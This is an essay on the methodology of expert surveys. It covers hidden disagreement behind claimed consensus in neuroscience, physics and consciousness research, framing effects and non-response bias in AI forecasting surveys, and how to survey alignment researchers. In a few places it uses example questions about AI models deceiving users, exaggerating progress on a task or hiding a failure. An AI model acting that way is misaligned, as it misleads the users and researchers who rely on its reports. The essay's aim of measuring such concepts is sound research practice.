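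The levels allow another interpretation of the error study. At the first level, a state either carries information about something or it doesn't, so it can't misrepresent anything. A researcher who used the word in this sense could refuse to say that the brain "misrepresents" a house without being confused. But most of Favela and Machery's respondents can't have meant this, because they readily agreed that the activity carried information about what the person saw and still hesitated to say that the activity represented it. They seem to have required something more of a representation. The survey didn't establish whether they all required the same thing, or whether they could have said what it was.

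Baker, Richmond and Cao, who had all commented on Favela and Machery's work, wrote *Use and usability* with others. They hope that researchers will say which notion of representation they are using. They do not try to agree on a definition themselves, and say there may be no single concept that even all of them would accept. A questionnaire could ask respondents which notion they are using in each vignette. Two people who both answered "yes, it represents faces" would then not count as agreeing if one meant only that the activity carries information and the other that the brain relies on it.

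## What happens when a claimed consensus is put to a survey?

A field's consensus can be as ambiguous as the word "represents". Surveys have asked quantum physicists, consciousness researchers and neuroscientists who study memory about the basics of their subjects. In each field, respondents agreed much more readily on a general statement than on what followed from it.

### Where the brain keeps its memories

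An engram is the lasting physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues (2016) declare "a clear consensus on where the memory engram is stored", namely in specific groups of synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Their paper, *What is memory?*, is a collection of short essays by leading researchers.

The essays emphasize different things. One argues that a memory lies in which neurons connect to which, and that the strength of those connections matters for recall but not for storage. Another treats spines, tiny protrusions that carry synapses, as the basic unit of storage. A third discusses evidence that changes in the cell nucleus, which affect how a neuron uses its genes, help retain memories. Most of these essayists could probably have agreed with the sentence about consensus.

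Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, put the claim to 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 came from a list of experts on engrams, and the other 279 had submitted work to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey approached the same issue from several directions, some much more specific than others:

| Question, in brief | Answers |
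|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist primarily of changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could anyone, in principle, read a specific memory from a complete static map of a brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How fine would the detail have to be? | Most would include structures about 500 nanometres across and leave out individual atoms, with no clear agreement in between |
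| How likely is it that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would keep enough information to decode some memories? | Median 41%, with peaks near 10% and 75% |

Taken alone, the answers to the first question seem to support the 2016 claim fairly well. But that claim leaves open how much detail is needed to read a memory. When asked about this, a majority said it would require measuring the types and locations of individual biological molecules, at least in some instances. At least about a fifth of respondents must therefore have said this while also agreeing that memories do not primarily consist of molecular details.

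Their answers may be consistent. The strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptor molecules it has, so someone could believe that memories lie in synaptic strengths and also that nobody can measure those strengths without counting molecules. But two people who agree about synapses may have very different ideas of what to look for. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that memory researchers have no agreed equivalent of the rule in genetics that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein.

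The drop from 70.5% to 45.6% is harder to interpret. When asked what else they might need besides a static map, 43% of respondents chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Some of them may agree with the 2016 claim that memory is stored in the structure, but doubt that anyone could read a memory from the map without knowing what the animal had lived through.

The question about preserved brains divided respondents most clearly. A statistical test supported the impression that the answers had two peaks, so rather few respondents gave an answer near the median of 41%. The median was also unstable. It was 50% in the conference group alone, and adding the small group of engram experts, whose median was 30%, lowered it by nine points.

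Respondents also guessed what other neuroscientists would say about preserved brains, and their guesses correlated strongly with their own estimates (0.76). They tended to expect colleagues to share their view of how likely decoding was, which looks like the false consensus effect. In earlier surveys, by contrast, alignment researchers and philosophers tended to underestimate how many colleagues agreed with them.

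The comments are another reason to treat the 70.5% figure with caution. Some respondents who agreed that memories lie primarily in connections called their answer "wild speculation" or said it could go either way, and others questioned what "primarily" meant. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have not yet analysed the hundreds of comments systematically.

The authors have an interest in the subject. Zeleznikow-Johnston, of Monash University, wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation (biostasis means preserving people in the hope of reviving them later), and McKenzie, of Apex Neuroscience, has written about brain preservation as a bridge to future medicine. Preserving a brain for that purpose makes little sense unless its structure holds the person's memories. The survey asked respondents to assume that preservation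 had gone perfectly, which probably raised their estimates. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have attracted enthusiasts for preservation in particular, and a median below 50% is not a strong result in the authors' favor.

### One name for several views of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but physicists disagree about what it implies about the world. They calculate with a wavefunction, a mathematical description of an object's state that gives the probability of each possible measurement result. Before a measurement, a particle's wavefunction may be spread over many places, yet the measurement finds the particle in only one. The Copenhagen interpretation, which many students learn first, holds that the particle had no definite position until it was measured. According to the physicist Robert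 Spekkens, this view has become so normal that it doesn't seem like an interpretation.

Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports a survey by the journal Nature, which emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received 1,101 responses. Respondents chose the interpretation they thought best:

| Interpretation | Rough idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Properties become definite only on measurement | 36% |
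| Epistemic approaches | The wavefunction represents information, not physical reality | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality | 15% |
| Pilot wave | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | Wavefunctions sometimes collapse without any measurement | 4% |
| Relational | Quantum states describe relations between systems | 4% |

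Most of the rest wrote in another view or chose none. Nature later admitted that it had wrongly grouped many worlds with "consistent histories", an interpretation without branching worlds, so the 15% may include a few people who reject the idea in the table.

Copenhagen leads comfortably, but its supporters disagree about something as basic as what the wavefunction is. Among them, 29% said that it represents something real, while 63% said that it only gives information about the probabilities of different results. These groups are roughly 10% and 23% of everyone in the survey. The larger group's view sounds a lot like that of people who support epistemic approaches, and Gibney notes that some modern versions of Copenhagen are epistemic. The direct question about the wavefunction is therefore a better guide to what physicists believe than the list of interpretations. Overall, 47% called the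 wavefunction a mathematical tool, 36% thought that it represented physical reality at least in part, and 8% called it a description of subjective beliefs.

Nature also asked about an experiment in which electrons pass through two slits in a screen and form a pattern like that of interfering waves. Scientific American's longer version of Gibney's article, *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, reports that most supporters of Copenhagen called it meaningless to ask whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits, but many others said that it does go through both.

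The philosopher Elise Crull suspects that physicists who choose the Copenhagen interpretation haven't reflected on it. That may be true of some, but the name is also ambiguous. It refers to a mixture of the views of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, who did not always agree, so two careful physicists could both choose it and give opposite answers about the wavefunction.

Another result may be similarly ambiguous. A physicist who measures one of a pair of linked particles learns what to expect from the other, however far away it is. Of the respondents, 39% said that this involves real "action at a distance". Taken literally, that could conflict with Einstein's theory of relativity, but the physicist Flaminia Giacomini points out that some respondents may have meant only that their information about the distant particle changes instantly.

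Only 24% of respondents said they were confident that their chosen interpretation was correct. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) describes this as modest confidence. That is probably right, but the answer options mixed how sure respondents were with whether they thought the interpretation was correct or just useful. "Confident" meant thinking the interpretation was correct, "fairly confident" that it was adequate, and "not confident" that it was merely the best one known or sometimes useful as a tool. A physicist who was certain that interpretations are only tools would have had to tick "not confident".

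Other surveys find similar support for Copenhagen but a larger group with no opinion. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 594 physicists (35.7%) chose Copenhagen. The questionnaire briefly defined each interpretation but described Copenhagen only as the view that a wavefunction collapses on measurement, which people could accept whether they think the wavefunction is real or just information. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), 28% of 81 respondents chose Copenhagen and 33% chose "no opinion". An earlier survey of 149 physicists, summarised in *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025), found 39% for Copenhagen and 36% with no preferred interpretation. Only 4% of Nature's respondents fell under "none of these/unknown", perhaps because physicists who don't care about the question ignored the email.

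### What consciousness researchers agree on

Almost every paper on consciousness describes its subject as what it is like to have an experience, or something close to that. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* warns that this apparent consensus "may be merely linguistic", because researchers disagree widely about what the phrase means.

*An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) supports the warning. It analyses the answers of 166 consciousness researchers who had attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019. The questionnaire had 22 main questions, and Francken and colleagues counted a result as a consensus only if more than 75% of respondents leaned the same way. The 70.5% in the memory survey would not have met that threshold.

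Only one of the general questions about consciousness met the standard. It was about Mary, an imaginary scientist who has lived in a black-and-white basement but knows everything about colour vision. Does she learn something new when she goes outside and sees colours? Almost 90% said yes. Francken and colleagues concede that the question should have said that Mary knew all the *physical* facts, since someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn. They think respondents knew the thought experiment well enough to fill in the missing word. Even so, people who answered yes may still disagree about whether consciousness is purely physical. Philosophers originally used Mary to argue that it is not, but people who think it is can also answer yes, for example by saying that she gains an ability to recognise red and not a new fact.

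Respondents were divided over what consciousness includes. About 61% thought that people experience more than they can access in thought, and 35% thought that being conscious of something requires a further mental state about that state. Respondents who favoured "higher-order" theories, which require the further state, tended to deny that people experience more than they can access, while supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system integrates information, tended to affirm it. Supporters of rival theories may therefore be explaining partly different things. Francken and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain a long-running argument over whether consciousness depends on the front or the back of the brain.

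Two other majority views seem to conflict. About 67% of respondents thought that a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness is possible, and 68% thought that something would be left out even after science had explained all its functional and behavioural properties. At least a third must have said both. The two answers are consistent if "functional" refers only to inputs and outputs and a biophysical explanation covers more than those, but Francken and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could have understood the second question in several ways.

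They also did not define "promising" when they asked about theories. Predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, came first with 61%, although hardly anyone at the time had developed it into a theory of consciousness. Respondents may have called it promising because nobody had tested it much. An earlier online survey, *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018), asked people to pick a theory but did not list predictive processing. Global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain, came first in that survey with only 28%.

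Respondents agreed more about method. They preferred to find out whether a person has consciously seen something by asking them, and ranked such reports well above measures of performance. This preference is in some tension with the majority view that people experience more than they have access to, because they couldn't report the part they lack access to.

In a more recent survey, *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned 247 people at two conferences in 2025, after telling them that "consciousness" always meant subjective experience. Three quarters said that newborns are typically conscious. But 87% said that newborns have conscious sensory experience, which makes them conscious by the survey's definition. At least 29 people must have ticked sensory experience without having answered yes to the first question. Perhaps they were agnostic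 and took the later question to mean "if newborns are conscious, what do they experience?"

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers also checked a published claim about disagreement. A 2023 article had said that there was no consensus on when consciousness begins, with proposals ranging from about 24 weeks of pregnancy to around a child's first birthday. In the survey, 44% chose late pregnancy, only 6% chose six months after birth or later, and 13% chose a time before the article's range. The article could still have been right about published theories, since a view needs only one advocate to appear in the literature. But these respondents were much less evenly split between the two ends of the range than a reader of the article might have assumed.

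### When does disagreement about foundations matter?

To check a consensus, a survey needs at least one question that people who accept the same slogan for different reasons would answer differently. Nature's question about the wavefunction revealed such a disagreement among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, and the question about physical detail revealed one among memory researchers. A field can still make progress despite such a disagreement. In Michel and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said that consciousness science was making progress, though many of them worked in the field. Memory researchers have made mice recall particular memories by shining light on the neurons that were active when the mice learned them, without agreeing on which details of those neurons store the memory.

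Quantum physics is the best example of a field succeeding without agreement on its foundations. Renato Renner, a physicist who studies those foundations, says in Gibney's article that "we wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me". Still, 86% of respondents to Nature's survey thought that attempts to interpret the mathematics were valuable. The interpretations broadly predict the same results, so physicists with opposite views of the wavefunction can do the same calculation and build the same device.

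In the other two fields, researchers' foundational views can affect their work. Someone preserving a brain has to know which details to save. Consciousness researchers who define their subject differently may choose different experiments, and Francken and colleagues worry that the findings will not build on one another. Interpretability and alignment research seem closer to these fields than to quantum physics because, for example, a model's measured rate of deception depends on how researchers define deception.

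## How much can the wording of a question change the answer?

A survey has to ask specific questions to find out what people mean by a slogan, but even small changes in wording can change the answers when the substance of the question stays the same. This is called a framing effect. The best measurements of framing effects among AI researchers come from surveys about when AI will reach various milestones. The forecasts discussed here are now out of date, since most are from 2023 and AI has advanced faster than most respondents expected, but the surveys are still useful because they gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups.

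### Asking for a date or for a chance

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Half of them, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half estimated the chance of reaching each milestone within a given number of years.

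One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any processing:

| Asked for years | Median answer | Asked for a chance | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until a 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
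| Until a 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| Until a 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

The median respondent expected a 50% chance after 20 years in the half asked for a number of years, but only after 40 years in the half asked for a probability. The two halves should have given compatible answers, because respondents were assigned to them at random.

To get an overall forecast, Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a curve. Suppose that someone's answers were exactly those on the left of the table. They give three points on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. The curve must start at zero and can never fall, because the chance that something has happened by a certain year can't be lower for a later year. Grace and colleagues used a gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers, and chose the values that make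 this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

Here each *p* is a probability from the respondent's answers and each *q* is the curve's height at the same year. In this example, the curve can pass within about two percentage points of all three answers. Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's curves year by year and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

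This happened after 17 years for the people asked for years and after 34 for the people asked for a chance. Combining the two halves with equal weight gave 2047. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the combined forecast's 13-year shift since the 2022 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the organisers had used one format in 2022 and the other in 2023, they could have reported a large change of opinion that never happened, or missed a real one.

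Curve fitting did not cause the gap, which is already visible in the table. A curve with two adjustable numbers often can't match three answers, and some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the overall forecast hardly changed.

The 2016 survey found the same effect in all its prediction questions. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) point out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that the two formats are logically equivalent. They say nobody knows which gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. Perhaps many respondents had no date in mind until they were asked, and took the numbers in the question as a hint about what was reasonable. Adamczewski notes that some people would call such opinions "undefined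 or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

### Every task or every occupation

A much larger gap appeared between two questions that seem to describe nearly the same event. In one, 1,714 respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence. In the other, 774 forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. But the forecast reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of labor. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

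Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may give a later date for all jobs. Despite the instructions, some respondents may also have thought about when employers would actually replace people.

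Because the questions differed in several ways at once, the survey can't show how much each difference mattered. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same instructions and randomly vary only whether the question says "tasks" or "occupations" and whether the specific jobs come first. If the gap depended on the order of the questions, the definitions might matter much less than they seem.

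The choice of question also affected what the public heard. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. He recommends pooling the two sets of answers, which moves the 50% point to 2073. The pooled date may suit a policymaker who wants a single forecast, but if the two groups were imagining different events, it describes neither. Separate results are more useful to anyone who wants to know what researchers mean by "automation".

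### Reporting a share of votes as a probability

Survey organisers can also misdescribe the question they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with a panel of 339 experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each as the best description of what had happened. The report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

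But the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compares this to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Either nearly all of them will or nearly none will, so someone who thinks there is a 51% chance of an eruption should predict about 100%.

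The same problem arises with AI, though the panel would probably be less united than volcanologists would be about an eruption. For example, one panellist might think that there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, and that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. This panellist should expect an average share of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%. Another might think that 30% will choose "rapid" whatever happens, because people will never agree on what the word means. Both would answer 30%, although the second could think rapid progress has any chance at all of happening.

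Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied to Bouchard that asking about future votes makes it possible to reward accurate forecasts. That is a good reason to ask the question, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as probabilities. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

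The correction can't show how respondents understood the question. One experienced forecaster who took part said afterwards that he had misread it. If others also gave their own probability of rapid progress, the 23% combines answers to different questions.

Bouchard originally objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that calling this slow might make respondents expect more from AI. Murphy answered that someone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Another commenter argued that the answers showed no sign of a strong framing effect. Bouchard replied that detecting one requires a second version of the question for comparison, just as a drug trial needs a control group.

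A later LEAP question avoided the confusion between votes and probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than 50% of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Their answers still depend on both what AI can do and whether the panel will recognise it.

### Examples that come with the question

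Bouchard also cites a 2023 study by the same institute as evidence of how large framing effects can be. Among respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. Among those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events such as being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

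AI researchers' answers may not be equally unstable, since the people in that study were college graduates, not AI specialists. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that the effect has been observed only once, and that a researcher who thought the chance was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The study also changed the examples and the answer format together, so it isn't clear which made the difference. Still, the examples may have mattered, so a survey that illustrates "deception" with a massive fraud might make respondents more lenient towards a model that exaggerates its progress on a task.

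AI Impacts' own questions about extinction gave much steadier results. In 2023, three wordings produced medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. But the 10% was for humans losing control of AI and this causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so this can't be more likely than AI causing the outcome in any way, which had a median of 5%. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. The same pattern had appeared in 2022, though, perhaps because naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

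### Writing questions about concepts

Framing effects are likely to be at least as troublesome in questions about goals or deception, because those words have less definite meanings than a date. The most important questions should therefore come in two wordings, assigned at random. For example, half the respondents could rate "The model had the goal of collecting the key", and the other half "The model was trying to collect the key". Everything else should stay the same, including the vignette and the order of the questions.

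Splitting respondents between two wordings makes each group smaller, which is a serious problem in a small field. If 200 people answer and opinion is about evenly split, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points between the two halves. One remedy is to use two vignettes. Each respondent sees one wording with the first vignette and the other wording with the second, and the pairing is chosen at random. Everyone then contributes to the comparison on both vignettes without seeing two versions of the same question.

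Each question should also cover only one thing. AI Impacts acknowledges that its phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes it unclear how likely respondents thought literal extinction was. The statement "The model deliberately deceived the user" also combines several claims. It would be better to ask separately whether the model's answer was misleading, whether the model had information that contradicted it, and whether the model gave the answer in order to mislead. A survey also needs separate questions to measure a respondent's own opinion, the share of colleagues they expect to agree, and their confidence in that prediction.

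A question should also state its reference class, the cases or people that a claim covers or compares. In the 2026 alignment polls, people disagreed about whether a subject was "neglected" partly because they compared it with different things. Similarly, "Models often deceive their users" could refer to all conversations or only to those in which a model has failed at a task and could hide the failure. A question that asks respondents to predict their colleagues' answers has to specify whether "colleagues" means the whole field or the people who take the survey.

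Finally, organisers should ask some respondents to restate the question. AI Impacts tested its survey by having people say aloud what they thought each question meant. That helps, but in 2023, 196 respondents still gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. A survey about concepts could ask a random subset of respondents, "What would have to be true for this statement to be correct?" They should see this question only after rating the statement, so that thinking about the definition doesn't change their rating.

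## Who should be asked, and what about those who do not answer?

A survey needs to reach the right people, however carefully its questions are worded. Philosophers are fairly easy to find because most work in philosophy departments. The 2020 PhilPapers survey could therefore define its target population as, roughly, the permanent staff of departments with at least four members in six mainly English-speaking countries, plus philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Alignment research has no such departments, and people disagree about who counts as an alignment researcher.

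It is safer to define the survey population by the work people do than by the label they use. The criterion could be spending at least a quarter of their working time on explaining what happens inside trained models. An academic might study whether a model's internal activity reveals false answers, but call this work "robustness" or "explainability" because they dislike the ideas they associate with "alignment". A survey addressed to "alignment researchers" would probably miss this person, who may also have unusual views about deception. The questionnaire can then ask whether respondents call themselves alignment researchers, and the organisers can check whether those who reject the label answer differently.

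### What each list leaves out

Surveys of AI researchers usually contact conference authors. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six leading venues and found email addresses for 92% of them. Anyone can check such a list, and it doesn't depend on whom the organisers know. But it leaves out company researchers who publish little, and a lot of alignment research appears only in workshops, preprints and blog posts. The list is also slightly out of date. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in 2022, so they missed anyone whose first paper came out in 2023. That would be a bigger problem in a field as new as interpretability.

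The organisers also have to pick out the relevant authors, and a keyword search can bias that choice. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found some of their memory experts by searching a medical database for "engram", which favours researchers who find the concept useful. Searching for "sparse autoencoder" would similarly miss people who avoid the method because they doubt that its units mean anything. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also searched for memory research that used a particular kind of electron microscopy. The organisers of an interpretability survey could likewise search for methods that both believers and sceptics use, such as changing a model's internal activity and recording the effect on its output.

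Staff lists can include company researchers who don't publish. But companies rarely make these lists public, so organisers often rely on someone inside to forward the questionnaire, as Bensinger did in 2021. They can then only estimate how many people received it. A list of organisations devoted to AI safety would also miss university groups and company teams that do the same work under another name.

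Posting a survey on a forum takes little effort and reaches independent researchers who have no employer or publications. However, it leaves the response rate unknown, as in AE Studio's survey. It also misses people who never visit the forum, probably including many of the academics who reject the label "alignment".

Fellowship programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, can identify everyone they have trained. But their alumni are mostly early in their careers and don't include researchers who entered the field before these programmes existed. Many alumni also learned the field's vocabulary from the same few mentors, so 50 matching definitions of "feature" might reflect the teaching of five people.

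A hand-picked panel can give thoughtful answers and respond again a year later, but its membership reflects its organisers' idea of the field. For example, most of the 14 people on CaML's panel focused on s-risks. Panels are better for testing questions than for estimating how common each view is among researchers.

It is best to combine several lists, remove duplicates, and record which lists each person was on. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many people are missing from all of them. For example, if one list has 300 names, another has 200, and 60 people are on both, then the second list contains a fifth of the people on the first. If it also contains a fifth of everyone else in the field, the field has about 1,000 people, and the two lists together cover only 440 of them. The true total is probably higher, because well-known researchers tend to be on both lists.

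### How many people answer?

Most people invited to take the survey will not respond. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of conference authors that had a higher response rate than most, and four out of five did not respond. The table compares it with surveys from earlier sections.

| Survey | Contacted | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
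| PhilPapers, philosophers, 2020 | 7,685 | 1,785 | 23% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, memory experts, 2024 | 273 | 33 | 12.1% |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, general neuroscientists, 2024 | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% |
| Nature, physicists, 2025 (from Scientific American) | over 15,000 | over 1,100 | about 7% |

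These rates aren't strictly comparable. PhilPapers counted only people who completed the survey, and its rate would be about 30% if it included the 487 who agreed to take part but didn't finish. The neuroscience survey counted people who stopped partway, and only 5.4% of the general neuroscientists answered every compulsory question. Nature also invited people at a physics meeting, so its rate is approximate.

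The response rate for a single question can be much lower than for the whole survey. Zhang and colleagues could use only 296 responses in their main forecasts, or 11% of the people they contacted, mostly because other respondents skipped the forecasting questions. Repeating a survey to track changes of opinion is even harder. When Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered a similar survey in 2016, only 24% replied.

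### The worst case

Suppose that a share *r* of the population responds and a share *p* of the respondents accept some claim. If a share *q* of the non-respondents would also accept it, the share of the whole population that accepts it is

*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*

We don't know *q*, but it must be between 0 and 1. The population share must therefore lie between *rp*, if every non-respondent rejects the claim, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if they all accept it.

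In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62.1% of those who answered the question favoured moral realism, and the response rate was 23%. If none of the non-respondents favoured it, the share among everyone surveyed would be 0.23 × 62.1%, or about 14%. If all of them did, it would be about 91%. Without some assumption about the non-respondents, we can't tell from the survey whether most philosophers are moral realists.

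*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same reasoning to election polls. The gap between the limits is always 1 − *r*, where *r* is the response rate, so a larger sample doesn't narrow it unless the response rate also rises. The usual margin of error shrinks as the sample grows because it covers only random sampling error and assumes non-respondents are just like respondents.

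Dominitz and Manski give the example of a poll from summer 2024 that called more than 113,000 American voters and got responses from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. They calculate that someone who knew nothing about the non-respondents should report 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. If one can safely assume that between 30% and 70% of non-respondents preferred Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points.

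The worst case is usually far too pessimistic, since it requires every non-respondent to hold the same view. Pollsters can check their estimates against the votes, but nobody will ever count what all interpretability researchers mean by "feature". So the organisers of a survey should say how different the non-respondents would have to be to change the conclusion, and readers can judge whether that difference is plausible. Moral realism would lack majority support among philosophers only if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents accepted it, 16 points below the share among respondents. If the two groups differ by at most 10 points, between 54% and 70% of philosophers are moral realists.

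### What narrows the range

One way to check for non-response bias is to compare respondents with non-respondents on publicly known traits. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had answered their survey and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as people on the list overall, women were 66% as likely, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents were more often academics and had published less influential work than non-respondents.

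Neither team thought this had badly distorted its results. In Grace and colleagues' survey, for example, academics and industry researchers gave the same median probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. But a shortage of industry researchers could matter more in a survey about concepts, because people who work together on the same tools may develop their own meanings for words.

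Organisers can correct for known differences by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. In an invented example, half of all interpretability researchers work at companies, but the respondents are 80 academics and 20 company researchers. A definition is acceptable to 70% of the academics and 40% of the company researchers, or 64% of all respondents. If each group counts for half, the result falls to 55%. However, each company researcher then counts as much as four academics, so the result would move by 12.5 points if five company researchers changed their answers in the same direction.

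PhilPapers made a correction of this kind. The organisers estimated each philosopher's specialism from their publications and their gender from their first name. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was about one and a half times as large among respondents as in the target population, and the share of women was about three quarters as large. Correcting for both lowered support for moral realism by only two percentage points, and only two answers in the survey moved by more than five. The largest change was in the share who said that true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54% to 45%. The organisers didn't also correct for region, partly because dividing respondents by all three characteristics would have left too few in each group. A survey of alignment researchers would run into this problem much sooner.

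This result is reassuring only about specialism and gender. Weighting assumes that the people in a group who answer think like those who don't. Dominitz and Manski point out that without an assumption of this kind, weighting does not narrow the worst-case range. If company researchers who are happy with their employer's terminology are more likely to respond, giving extra weight to the company researchers who respond could even make the results less accurate.

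The alternative is to get more people to answer. Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one small trial group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also got a much lower response rate from an unpaid trial group of general neuroscientists, and then offered all the general neuroscientists $20. The memory experts they had surveyed earlier responded at a higher rate, but this doesn't show that the experts were more interested, because they were offered $75 and sent four reminders instead of two. Payment may also change who responds, since $50 means more to a student than to a well-paid company researcher.

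Grace and colleagues also told people only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so that their opinions would be less likely to affect whether they took part. An invitation to a survey about features could similarly mention "concepts in AI research" without revealing which ones are in dispute.

Reminders can also provide evidence about non-respondents, because people who answer only after the third reminder would not have answered if the organisers had stopped after the second. If 70% of the earliest respondents accept a definition but only 50% of the latest do, support is probably lower still among those who never reply. This evidence is weak, since late respondents did eventually answer and some may have been on holiday.

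In a small field, a better option is to choose some non-respondents at random and personally ask each one to answer two or three key questions. Suppose that 25% of people answer the full survey, and 60% of the randomly chosen non-respondents answer the short one. Those replies can stand for 60% of all non-respondents, so the share of the field whose views are unknown falls from 75% to 30%. Estimates based on those replies have their own margin of error, which is large if the organisers contact only a few dozen people.

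### When everyone knows everyone

In a small field, one organisation can determine the result. Suppose 120 researchers respond, 40 of them from the same company. If 90% of those 40 use "feature" to mean a unit of an SAE, but only 40% of the other respondents do, the overall figure is 57%. The survey would show a majority using the word this way, even though most respondents outside the company do not. The organisers should therefore report the main results with and without the largest organisation, and separately for companies, universities and nonprofits.

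Subgroup results are useful even when no organisation dominates. According to Scientific American, almost half of the experimental physicists in Nature's survey favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, compared with 33% of theorists and 20% of those who had done research on the philosophy or foundations of quantum physics. The overall figure of 36% therefore depends on how many people from each group responded.

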